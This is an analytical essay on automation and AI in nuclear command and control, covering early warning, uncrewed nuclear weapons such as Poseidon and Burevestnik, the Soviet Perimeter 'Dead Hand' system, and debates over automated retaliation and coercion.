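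The Soviet Union also tried to automate a broader kind of assessment. VRYAN, a KGB computer program, compared the strength of the two superpowers so that Soviet leaders would know when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike could keep the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit data that fitted their leaders' fears, and the program's results then strengthened those fears. VRYAN was a decision-support system that couldn't launch weapons, and the leaders who read its output were fully in the loop.

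Intelligence staffs in conventional wars can make the same mistake, but they soon find out whether they were right. Nobody has data on what precedes a surprise nuclear attack, because none has ever happened. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that experts cannot write reliable rules for recognising preparations for one, and that a program trained on past data could at best flag unusual activity.

Planners do most nuclear targeting in peacetime, using computers to work out which warhead can reach which target and when. Automation also makes retargeting very fast. According to a 1996 account cited by Horowitz and colleagues, the United States and Russia could each retarget their whole missile force in about ten seconds. In a conventional war, software increasingly proposes new targets during the fighting, and officers have to judge them at the pace of combat.

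Authorization is the least automated task, because machines do little more than transmit the president's conversation with his commanders. According to Klare, software that would judge an enemy's intentions and propose countermoves was still at an early stage of development in 2020. In conventional forces, many commanders have the authority to attack, and they can also delegate it to a machine in advance by switching on an automatic mode.

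### From the order to the target

Machines have helped transmit nuclear orders for more than half a century. The American Strategic Automated Command Control System began operating in 1968. A person had to start it, but it could then deliver the order even if an attack destroyed the command centres. Moscow had its own automated broadcast network for the same purpose. These systems relay a decision that someone has already made. Communication with conventional forces more often goes both ways, and a drone's operator can change his mind until the last seconds.

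At least two people have to act together to launch a nuclear weapon. Once the launch crews have checked the order and sent the signal, computers run the rest of the sequence. In conventional war, by contrast, one pilot can release a bomb, and the Phalanx gun system can fire without anyone pressing a button.

During flight, the missile's computer navigates by measuring the missile's acceleration and, in some types, by sighting stars. Nobody can recall or redirect the missile. Recent versions of the Tomahawk, a conventional American cruise missile, can circle over an area and accept a new target by satellite link, so people keep more control over some conventional missiles after launch than over nuclear ones.

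The table rates each task roughly on Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, using public accounts of American practice.

| Function | What machines do | What people do | Level | Conventional counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Detect and track missiles, raise the alarm | Watch the output, look for faults | 7 | Similar sensors, but some can trigger a weapon directly |
| Attack assessment | Predict impact points, combine sensor data | Judge whether the attack is real, report their confidence | 4 | Staffs can check their judgments against events |
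| Planning and targeting | Match warheads to targets, load new targets | Choose targets and prepare options in peacetime | 3–4 | Software proposes targets during the fighting |
| Authorization | Carry the briefing and the order | The president decides | 1 | Many commanders decide, some of whom delegate to a machine |
| Transmission | Relay the order over several channels | Write and send the order | 5 | Two-way contact, with room for corrections |
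| Launch | Run the launch sequence | Check the order, unlock, give the signal together | 5 | One person or a machine can fire |
| Flight to the target | Navigate and release the warheads | Nothing | 10 | Some weapons accept new orders, others search for targets |

### Always and never

Much of this pattern comes from the always/never requirement, which is that weapons must always work when a valid order arrives and never work otherwise. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, considers it effectively impossible to meet both demands completely. How much they conflict depends on the task.

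In guidance, the requirement that nuclear weapons always work when ordered hardly conflicts with the requirement that they never detonate otherwise. A better computer makes a properly ordered missile more likely to reach its target, and it can't start a war because it only takes over after launch. Engineers can test it by firing missiles without live warheads and measuring how far they miss. Automation can also serve the second requirement directly. Warheads contain devices that keep the firing circuit open until a sensor registers the acceleration of a real flight, which helps prevent a detonation if someone drops the weapon.

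Warning systems produce false alarms, but a false alarm cannot launch a weapon by itself as long as a person has to act on it. Designers can therefore make the sensors sensitive enough to catch almost every real attack and rely on crews to reject the false alarms. This works only if the crews have enough time and independence to reject them.

The two demands conflict directly at the authorization step. A machine could issue the order after an attack had killed the president, which would help weapons "always" work. But no later step would catch its mistakes, because launch crews can check whether an order is genuine but not whether the attack is. Suppose a program reassessed the evidence every minute and wrongly ordered a launch once in ten million assessments. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the program would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every nineteen years. Running the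 program in peacetime without the power to launch could give some idea of its error rate on quiet days, but little idea of its error rate in a crisis, when sensors are damaged and both sides' forces are moving.

Presidents make mistakes, as machines do, and nobody knows the error rate of either. The case for keeping presidents in charge is that they can wait, ask for another source, and consider whether anyone has a reason to attack. Human control is not safer in every case, however. Coded locks and two-person rules exist because a crew might launch without an order, and a lock that blocks such a launch makes the weapon safer.

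### What AI does in nuclear command today

Most of the older automation applies if-then rules that people wrote, as an aircraft's autopilot does, and fails in situations the rules don't cover. Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, finds patterns in large amounts of data. It usually handles more situations, but it can fail in conditions unlike its training data, and often nobody can establish why it gave a particular answer. Horowitz and colleagues expected in 2019 that cautious bureaucracies would be slow to trust it with nuclear operations. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, also saw slower adoption than in other military fields, but added that adoption might simply be more secret.

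Public statements since then mostly support the expectation of slow adoption. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Scharre and fellow analyst Michael Depp said the Pentagon was giving nuclear AI lower priority than uses such as intelligence analysis, planning and office work. They cited cybersecurity for NC3 as an example of nuclear work that continued. Such software protects the network and has no part in deciding whether a nuclear attack is real.

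In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. He also quoted General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who had told senators that March that the command "will use AI/ML [machine learning] to enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Shanahan's assessment and Cotton's plan are compatible only if software that speeds up a decision lies outside the formal procedure for making it. That distinction may match the formal organisation, but an officer with seven minutes to advise the president probably won't notice it.

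Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads the command, has listed NC3 modernisation and AI integration among the Pentagon's current projects. His list does not establish that the AI is going into NC3. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The promise permits AI in those actions as long as a person takes part.

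AI can also affect a nuclear decision through data from outside NC3. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that NC3 was "intertwined" with Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's planned network for sharing battlefield data among its forces. He said some nuclear parts would stay separate. Klare infers that in a crisis, automated reports about conventional fighting would flow into the assessment of the nuclear threat and might change it.

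The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further, arguing from contracts and commanders' statements that the Pentagon is bringing AI into systems that predict a nuclear launch before it happens and identify what the United States could disable to prevent it. Its tone is openly alarmed, and contracts are better evidence of what an agency wants than of what its crews use. If the claim is right, though, such a system could prompt a decision before early-warning systems have anything to detect.

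The public does not know which American NC3 components contain machine learning, or whether the software that classifies satellite detections uses it. It is also unclear whether officers who brief a president must say when AI has shaped a report. Shanahan wants such disclosure for generative AI, which suggests that no firm rule exists. Outsiders know even less about other countries' systems. Russia opened a National Defense Control Center in Moscow in 2014 that combines information for conventional and nuclear operations, and China is investing heavily in software to help its forces recognise and respond to a disarming attack.

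Hruby and Miller judge AI relatively low-risk in communications and decision support, but highly risky in automated retaliation. Their judgment seems sound for communications, because a receiver can check whether a message arrived intact. It is harder to accept for decision support, because the president has no quick way to tell a misleading assessment from a good one.

### Autonomy in flight and autonomy in the decision

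People don't usually call a ballistic missile an autonomous weapon, even though it flies for up to half an hour without human control. The American definition requires a weapon to select targets as well as engage them. A human sets the missile's target before launch, and the missile cannot choose another. It also doesn't look for the target, so if it was aimed at a mobile launcher that has since driven away, the warhead explodes over the launcher's old position.

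The default settings of Russian missiles are slightly harder to classify. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other from day to day, and the United States reportedly aimed its own at the open ocean. Russian missiles reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if they launch without a flight plan. The computer then supplies a target that nobody has ordered it to attack that day, but it only looks up one that a planner stored earlier, so the missile is still not autonomous in the American sense. The setting still matters a great deal, because a missile launched by accident would hit the United States instead of the sea.

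Autonomy in flight is the ability to navigate, steer and evade defences without further human help, while autonomy in the decision is the ability to choose whether or what to attack. A ballistic missile has complete autonomy in flight and none in the decision. The reverse would be true if a computer ordered a nuclear strike and human pilots flew the bombs to their targets. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons do little to clarify this distinction for nuclear forces because, as *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) points out, the convention under which they take place covers only conventional arms.

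With a ballistic missile, the order to launch is also the order to strike. Horowitz and colleagues note that this need not be true of a weapon that can loiter, which a state could launch and let circle for hours before deciding whether to attack. It would then matter whether the weapon could still receive orders, whether the state could recall it, and whether the state or the weapon itself could change the target.

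### Uncrewed nuclear weapons

The Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo 24 metres long, with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres. Its purpose is to cross an ocean and explode a nuclear warhead near an enemy coast. In late October 2025, President Putin announced that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had started and run for "a certain period of time" (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). He did not say how far the torpedo went. In May 2026, he said work on it was in its final stage (TASS, *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*).

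Russian military blogs say the Khabarovsk, a submarine that can reportedly carry six of these torpedoes, first went to sea on 17 August 2026. It still had to complete its trials and gain the navy's acceptance, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*. The Poseidon therefore seems close to service, though the only evidence that the 2025 test succeeded is Putin's word.

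Russia has not disclosed whether it can recall a Poseidon. Radio travels badly through seawater, so the torpedo is probably out of contact for most of its journey. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at 70 knots it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and 57 hours from the Barents Sea. Even at the 100 knots that some reports give, the shorter trip would take about 29 hours. Two governments could agree on a ceasefire in that time and still be unable to stop the torpedo. A recall link would reduce this danger, but it could fail or be hacked.

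Loitering would be a bigger change. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, thinks a Poseidon could in theory stay at sea for a long time, according to Gazzetta's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*. If the waiting torpedo attacks only on a signal from Moscow, a human still decides, but if it follows a rule in its own computer, such as attacking when signals stop, the weapon has autonomy in the decision. Nothing public indicates that Russia has built such a rule into Poseidon.

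Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that a Poseidon could select its own target. But Putin has named both coastal sites and aircraft carrier groups as targets. Coastal sites are fixed, so a torpedo aimed at one resembles a slow ballistic missile. A carrier group moves hundreds of kilometres in a day, so to hit one after a long journey, the torpedo would need either fresh instructions or the ability to search for ships and recognise the right ones. That ability would bring it close to the American definition of an autonomous weapon. One Russian report suggested that Poseidon might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects it to take simple, fairly direct routes because these are more reliable. Evasion would also only give it more autonomy in how it travels, not in how it selects targets.

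The Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine. Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of general staff, reported that on 21 October 2025 one flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, roughly the speed of an airliner. Many Western experts doubt that such an engine can be reliable, and US officials blamed the missile for a 2019 explosion that killed seven people, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*.

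Putin declared the decisive tests of the Burevestnik cruise missile complete, but said in the same conversation that Russia still had to "determine the possible uses" of the missile. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported that two aircraft that record missile tests had reached the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya by 23 August, which may have been a sign of another test flight. Russia does not appear to have put the missile into service.

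If its range is as long as Russia claims, a Burevestnik could circle for many hours before attacking, and an opponent who detected one in the air couldn't tell whether an attack had begun. Russia has not said whether the missile can receive a recall order or a new target. Gerasimov said it could hit highly protected sites at any distance with guaranteed precision, according to Observador's *Putin apresenta míssil de cruzeiro nuclear "único no mundo"* (2025). This suggests that its targets are fixed and have known coordinates, which would make the Burevestnik a very long-range version of an ordinary cruise missile.

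North Korea claims to have a smaller weapon of the Poseidon type. In March 2023 its state media announced that an underwater drone called Haeil ("tsunami") had cruised for 59 hours and then detonated a test warhead. South Korea's military thought the claims were exaggerated or invented. A drone that cruises for more than two days must navigate by itself for most of that time. It is unknown whether North Korea can recall or redirect the drone, or whether it works.

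All these weapons destroy themselves in the attack, whereas a bomber can carry nuclear weapons on patrol and bring them home. The American B-21 has flown with pilots since 2023, but the Air Force designed it so that it could also fly without them. Air Force officers have firmly opposed flying it without pilots when it carries nuclear weapons. General Robin Rand, then in charge of the bombers, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop" very much, particularly for nuclear missions. A Russian air force general said in 2012 that his country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

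An uncrewed bomber would have some advantages. American B-2 crews have flown missions of at most about 40 hours, while an uncrewed aircraft has already flown for 80. With refuelling, an uncrewed bomber could stay up for days, which would make it less likely to be destroyed on the ground and give leaders longer to decide, and unlike a missile it could turn back.

Horowitz and colleagues object that a state which sent such an aircraft on patrol would have delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to a radio link and the aircraft's software. That objection is overstated if the bombs stay locked until a human sends a code, since a person still makes the decision. But an enemy who jams the link also blocks the code. The designers would have to choose whether a bomber that loses its link returns home, possibly failing to carry out a valid order, or attacks on its own. The crew of a piloted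 bomber can hold the code, notice that something is wrong and disable the weapon by hand. An instruction to return home does not always work either. A US stealth drone crashed in Iran in 2011, and Iran obtained its technology.

| Weapon | Recall | Loitering | Contact after launch | Change of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | No | No | None needed | No |
| Poseidon | Not public | Possible in theory | Probably lost for most of the journey | No evidence; moving ships would require it |
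| Burevestnik | Not public | Possible if the range claims are true | Not public | Not public |
| Haeil | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| B-21 without a crew | Yes, while the link works | Yes, for days with refuelling | An enemy could jam it | Yes, by its operators |

### Insecure states and riskier autonomy

Russia and the United States have the largest nuclear forces, but Russia is building uncrewed nuclear weapons while American commanders reject them. Horowitz and colleagues offer a general explanation for such differences. In outline, it runs as follows:

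1. More autonomy can protect a state's ability to retaliate, through faster warning, orders that get through after an attack, or weapons that are harder to destroy.
2. It also makes an accidental or mistaken nuclear attack more likely.
3. A state that is sure of its second strike gains little from the added protection, because it can wait to see whether an alarm is real and still retaliate.
4. A state that doubts its second strike gains much more, because one missed attack might leave it with nothing to fire.
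5. Insecure states are therefore more willing to accept risky forms of autonomy.

The argument depends on how a state weighs false alarms against missed attacks. Chinese officials reportedly worry more about missed attacks and American officials more about false alarms, and China has the smaller force and weaker early warning. Russia's behaviour also fits the argument. Putin presented the Poseidon as an answer to American missile defences, and TASS traces the Burevestnik to the American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited those defences. The summary of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, likewise says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

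States that are confident in their second strike also automate, which is a problem for this argument. The United States built its automated order network in the 1960s, when its submarines already gave it a strong second strike. Horowitz and colleagues could fairly reply that their argument concerns *risky* autonomy, and that a network which relays a president's order is not especially risky. But the argument then works only if we can identify the risky forms of autonomy without looking at which states adopt them.

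Insecurity is also hard to measure independently. Russia has well over a thousand deployed warheads, many of them on submarines and mobile launchers, and by most outside estimates it could retaliate after any attack. Its leaders may still feel insecure, but if the main evidence for this is that they build weapons like the Poseidon, then explaining those weapons by insecurity is circular. Their complaints about missile defence are separate evidence, but fairly weak, because governments like to describe new weapons as defensive.

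Motives other than fear of a foreign first strike could produce the same weapons. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a ruler who fears a coup might automate his nuclear forces so that fewer officers can interfere. A state might also want to frighten an opponent. In Horowitz and colleagues' analysis, the Poseidon adds only marginally to Russian retaliation because it can reach only coastal targets. This limited role fits a wish to frighten at least as well as a fear of being disarmed.

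Even a truly insecure state has other choices. It can build more mobile missiles, keep its forces on higher alert or let field commanders launch under certain conditions. Some of these are dangerous too, but they don't require trust in new software. A state with only a few surviving weapons also has more reason to avoid unreliable autonomy, because it loses more if one of them malfunctions or is hacked. Under Premise 4, autonomy improves security, but it could easily make a state with a small force less secure.

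Horowitz and colleagues expect most nuclear states to avoid automating warning and command much further, because those states know about automation bias. One exception they name is a state that fears losing its ability to strike back. The argument that insecurity leads states to automate is plausible as a tendency, but nine nuclear states and a handful of known cases are too few to test it properly.

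Boulanin warns that a state might adopt untested technology or change its nuclear doctrine merely because it believed an opponent's AI could defeat its retaliation. Better submarine-hunting drones could have this effect even if they never found a submarine.

More autonomy does not always mean more danger overall, however. Former Soviet officers have said that Perimeter, a partly automated retaliation system, was meant to relieve their leaders of the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. If they were right, an insecure state may accept a greater risk of accident to reduce the risk of a hasty decision.

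## Automated nuclear retaliation

In automated retaliation, a machine can order a nuclear strike or release the weapons itself when set conditions are met. These usually include signs of a nuclear attack and a loss of contact with the country's leaders. The leaders still decide whether to switch the machine on, but the machine then determines whether an attack has happened.

In a launch on warning, by contrast, the leaders are alive and decide within minutes, before the warheads arrive. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of Soviet land-based missiles, described the Soviet timings in a 1992 interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Satellites would detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radars would confirm it about 14 minutes before. If the leaders then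 took ten minutes to decide, they had four minutes left. Once they gave the order, automated systems carried it to the launch sites in 13 seconds, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready.

A leader can also delegate launch authority to officers in advance. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that American commanders had such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. They could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. A machine could use the same conditions, but an officer can doubt the evidence and wait.

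Each new British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each of the country's missile submarines, where it stays sealed in a safe. The commander opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the government, reportedly after checks such as whether BBC radio is still broadcasting. The letter may tell him to retaliate, hold fire or use his own judgement, and only the prime minister knows which. As with automated retaliation, a leader may decide before an attack whether to retaliate, but people still have to establish that the attack happened and fire the missiles.

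### The Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built the only known system that comes close to automated retaliation, Perimeter, informally called the Dead Hand. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the Soviet Union designed its command system to cope with a surprise attack, even though an unprovoked nuclear strike was very unlikely even when relations were at their worst. Korobushin recalled in his interview that the Soviet side was very afraid of an American first strike. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines and colleagues that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted that their missiles and communications could withstand a first strike and still respond effectively. Colonel Valery Yarynich got the troubled Perimeter project to work, and the system went on combat duty in 1985, according to an account of his career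 in West Hawaii Today (2012).

Combining Blair's account with that of Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, the system works roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a radio station in a bunker outside Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for the effects of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as radiation, ground shock and a jump in air pressure.
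3. If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system treats the leaders as dead too and passes launch authority to the crew in a protected bunker.
5. Command rockets take off. They carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, and during a flight of about 30 minutes they broadcast launch orders to the missile fields below.
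6. The surviving missiles fire. In Blair's account they do so automatically, without any action by their local crews.

If the link to the leadership holds and there are no further signs of attack for some time, the system reportedly shuts down again, on the assumption that someone is alive to decide. Leaders can therefore keep control by staying in contact, and the system takes effect only once they can no longer stop it.

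The rockets worked in a test on 13 November 1984, when US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair explains that the first was a command rocket, which relayed a launch order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, and the SS-18 then flew to a test area in Kamchatka. The General Staff had started the exercise by sending the activation message, so it covered the first step and the last two, but not the steps in between. It did not test whether the sensors would start the sequence after a nuclear explosion near Moscow, so it provides little evidence of how much of the decision the machine could make.

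### The disputed human role

Former Soviet officials contradict one another about whether a person had to approve the launch. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets and that there was "no need for anyone to push a button." Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed such a trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it and it "was never realized." Surikov added that Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin himself.

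General Andrian Danilevich, another former member of the General Staff, agreed with Surikov. According to the summary of his interview in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), the Soviets explored automatic triggers, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing them. Several other interviewees said the trigger was in place but switched on only in a crisis.

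These accounts put Perimeter at very different points on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale:

| Account | Last human act | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin: sensors trigger the rockets | Officers switch the system on | 10 |
| Blair: a small team carries out mechanical procedures and the rest is automatic | The team performs its tasks | 5 if the team may refuse, close to 10 if it may not |
| Yarynich: authority passes to a bunker crew | The crew decides and launches the rockets | 5 |
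| Surikov and Danilevich: no automatic trigger | Commanders decide and launch the rockets | 1 for the decision, 5 for relaying it |

The version with a bunker crew seems the most likely. Akhromeev became chief of staff in September 1984, so he could have rejected the automatic trigger just before the rest of the system entered service. The sensors would then have informed the crew rather than fired the rockets. This would reconcile Surikov's account with those of Yarynich and Blair, though not with Korobushin's. However, the Korobushin and Surikov interviews were recorded in notes rather than on tape, and no public Soviet document settles the matter.

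If the crew could refuse to launch, Perimeter does not quite meet the definition of automated retaliation. It is delegation in advance, with a machine determining when it takes effect. The quality of human control then depends on a few people underground. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button, while an extract from the book *The New Fire* in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* stresses how junior he would be. With no contact with his superiors and little evidence apart from the machine's readings, he might not feel free to refuse.

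Perimeter probably still exists. Nicholas Thompson, the journalist who interviewed Yarynich, said in 2009 that it was in place but on lower alert, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that it was working and that Russia had improved it. Perimeter can deliver an order when nobody is left to give one, but Yesin pointed out, in remarks translated by the blog Russian Defense Policy, that it can launch only the missiles that survive the first strike.

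### The doomsday machine and the threat that leaves something to chance

In 1960, the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a computer connected to enough nuclear explosives to destroy all human life and programmed to set them off if the Soviet Union crossed a specified line. He used this "doomsday machine" to test the view that a deterrent is better the more frightening and certain it is, and did not propose building it. The machine would be extremely frightening and nearly certain to respond, yet almost nobody would want it, because one error or misjudged provocation would kill everyone. A deterrent therefore also has to be controllable and to limit the damage if it fails.

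The machine does, however, make threats of retaliation more credible. Once an attack has destroyed a country, killing millions of people on the other side would not bring anyone back, so an attacker might hope that the survivors would see no point in it. This doubt is stronger when a state threatens nuclear use over something smaller than its own survival. Carrying out such a threat against an opponent that can retaliate would be close to suicide, so the opponent may not believe it. A machine that follows its program regardless of the consequences removes a leader's chance to reconsider.

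Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, offered a less drastic solution, the "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, his partner won't believe him, because both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip. This only requires him to accept a greater risk of falling, and his partner may give in to end that risk.

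Schwartz and Horowitz apply this reasoning to automated launch, which they also compare to a driver in a game of chicken throwing his steering wheel out of the window. The driver makes a collision certain unless the other car swerves, whereas the climber creates a risk that he can reduce by stepping back. A perfectly reliable launch system is like the discarded steering wheel because it fires if and only if the opponent crosses the line. An unreliable system adds a risk like that of standing near the edge, but this risk exists even if the opponent does not cross the line.

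### A proposal for an American system

In 2019, two American deterrence specialists suggested that the United States might need an automated system of its own. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, reason roughly as follows:

1. An attacker will hold back only if it expects the United States to retaliate.
2. To retaliate, the United States must detect the attack, decide on a response and send the order in time.
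3. New Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, are shrinking the time available, perhaps below what a president needs.
4. Software could detect an attack and order one of the responses that the president had approved beforehand, fast enough to keep up.
5. The other ways out of the problem also carry serious risks and costs.

They conclude that an automated system deserves serious consideration, though they say their main concern is the lack of time rather than any one remedy. They also point out that their system would assess the incoming attack and select the response, whereas Perimeter could only trigger a general launch.

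Deterrence requires an attacker to expect retaliation, but retaliation doesn't have to be fast, because submarines at sea can fire after the first warheads have landed. The remaining worry is that nobody would be left to give the submarines an order. In a reply, *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst O'Brien (2019) argues that there are cheaper remedies for this. He suggests mobile command posts, restoring mid-air refuelling to the next presidential aircraft, or giving submarine commanders a letter of last resort.

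O'Brien also denies that warning time is shrinking much. Russia's Avangard glider flies unpredictably, but over long distances it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so a president would have more time, even without knowing where it would land. The Poseidon torpedo can't reach Strategic Command in Nebraska, and submarines that could launch cruise missiles at Washington have existed for decades. These are good arguments against the claim that warning time is shrinking, but they don't address the claim that it is already very short. Lowther and McGiffin mention a hypersonic cruise missile that could strike six minutes after launch, possibly before a president had been briefed.

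An automated system would not help much against a stealthy missile either. It would shorten the time needed to decide, but it depends on the same satellites and radars as the president. If the missile escapes detection, the software has nothing to respond to until the explosion. The system would save the most time in a large ballistic missile attack on the silos, which the sensors detect early. But a fast decision is unnecessary in such an attack, because the submarines could still retaliate after the silos were hit.

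Lowther and McGiffin consider three alternatives to automated retaliation: a second-strike force better able to survive, a policy of striking first when an attack seems imminent, and threatening opponents with equally short warning so that they agree to arms control. Their objections to striking first and to imposing short warning are convincing. They object to a stronger second-strike force partly because it would mean accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But an automated reply could save those people only by deterring the attack, which a second-strike force also does.

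### False activation, secrecy and the lack of a way back

The most serious objection to letting software order nuclear retaliation is that it might do so by mistake. Lowther and McGiffin concede that a program cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as one learned the board game Go. O'Brien adds that a Go player can always see the board, whereas in a crisis an opponent would feed the sensors misleading data and might then destroy some of them. Even people would struggle to interpret the remaining data, and he sees no sign that a computer would do better.

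Perimeter is safer than the American proposal in one respect, because it requires actual explosions. A false report of missiles in flight, such as the Soviet one in 1983, could not have set it off by itself, but the American system would act on such data. Perimeter also requires two conditions at once, and an earthquake is unlikely to produce radiation or cut every link to Moscow. When Korobushin's interviewer asked about earthquakes, the general answered only that the system was off in peacetime. In a crisis it would be on, and the two conditions would no longer be independent, because a single nuclear explosion, even an accidental one, could damage the communications whose loss counts as proof that the leaders are dead. A RAND report available from Russia Matters lists a false indication of attack in the Dead Hand as one of three ways a nuclear launch might start by mistake.

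An opponent who hacked the system could remove the deterrent by disabling it or start a war by triggering it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many players exploited cyber vulnerabilities in an enemy's nuclear command when they had the chance. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack.

A doomsday machine also can't deter an adversary that doesn't know it exists. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which popularised Kahn's idea, the Soviets have built such a machine but not yet announced it. The real Soviet Union never announced Perimeter. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Lowther and McGiffin, however, claim that the United States learned of Perimeter and adapted its nuclear doctrine to signal that it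 would not target Soviet leaders directly. Even if they are right, Perimeter's deterrent effect depended on American intelligence discovering it.

Former Soviet officers have said that Perimeter was meant to keep their leaders from launching in haste. Yarynich told Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, that the system took sole responsibility away from senior politicians and officers. A leader could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. If that was its purpose, secrecy matters less, because the system could prevent a hasty launch without the Americans knowing about it. This is the best argument for such a system. Submarines or a letter of last resort can provide the same reassurance without an automatic trigger, but only if the leader trusts them to survive.

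Announcing a system doesn't fully solve the problem, because an opponent must also believe that it is switched on. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand during a public quarrel with President Trump in the summer of 2025, and Trump said he was moving two nuclear submarines in response. Medvedev's remark was alarming, but it didn't reveal whether the system was switched on. A government could offer better proof by revealing how its system works, but that would help anyone who wanted to hack it.

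Finally, automated retaliation may be impossible to stop once it begins. A human commander can stop after the first salvo, or decide that the explosion was an accident. Perimeter's rockets would transmit orders for a massive launch whatever the size of the attack, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Designers could add an override, as Schwartz and Horowitz note, but an opponent who knows about it has less reason to believe the threat. Any safeguard that lets the threatening state change its mind weakens the commitment that automation was meant to create.

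### A simple model of an automated threat

A simple model can show when automation would help a state that uses nuclear threats to coerce others. Suppose a state threatens to use nuclear weapons unless its target gives something up. The target yields if the chance of nuclear use, multiplied by the loss the target would suffer, is greater than the value of what is at stake. If, for illustration, the stake is worth 10 and the loss is 1,000, the target yields when the chance of nuclear use is above 1 per cent.

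If a leader controls the weapons, the target may think there is only a 0.5 per cent chance that he would use them. The expected loss from resisting is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, which is less than the loss of 10 from yielding, so the target resists. If the leader hands the decision to a machine and the perceived chance rises to 3 per cent, the expected loss from resisting rises to 30 and the target yields. The threat can therefore work even if nobody wants a nuclear war and the chance of one remains small.

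A machine that can fire by mistake may do so even if the target yields, but the model so far assumes that yielding makes the target completely safe. Let *p* be the chance of nuclear use if the target resists and *q* the chance if it yields. Yielding reduces the chance of nuclear use by only *p* − *q*, so the target yields only if (*p* − *q*) × 1,000 is greater than 10. The threatening state also suffers if the machine fires, because its opponents retaliate. Suppose that it too values the stake at 10 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war.

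| Control of the weapons | *p* | *q* | Expected loss the target avoids by yielding | Target's choice | Threatener's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.5% | 0% | 5 | Resists | −5 |
| Machine, few false activations | 3% | 0.4% | 26 | Yields | 10 − 4 = +6 |
| Machine, more false activations | 3% | 1.5% | 15 | Yields | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Machine, many false activations | 3% | 2.5% | 5 | Resists | −30 |

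The threat benefits the state making it only if the chance of false activation, *q*, is below 1 per cent. Between 1 and 2 per cent, the target yields, but the risk to the threatening state outweighs its gain. Above 2 per cent, yielding hardly makes the target safer, so the threat fails. Automation therefore helps a state coerce others only if the machine activates in response to defiance and rarely otherwise. The state would have to know *q* to within a fraction of a per cent, even though it can never test the machine in a real crisis.

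The model leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that the target yields quickly and has the machine switched off, which would reduce *q*. The target may also make its own threat, or refuse to yield because it expects further demands. Still, a general fear of accidents isn't enough to make a threat work.

### Experiments on British legislators and the public

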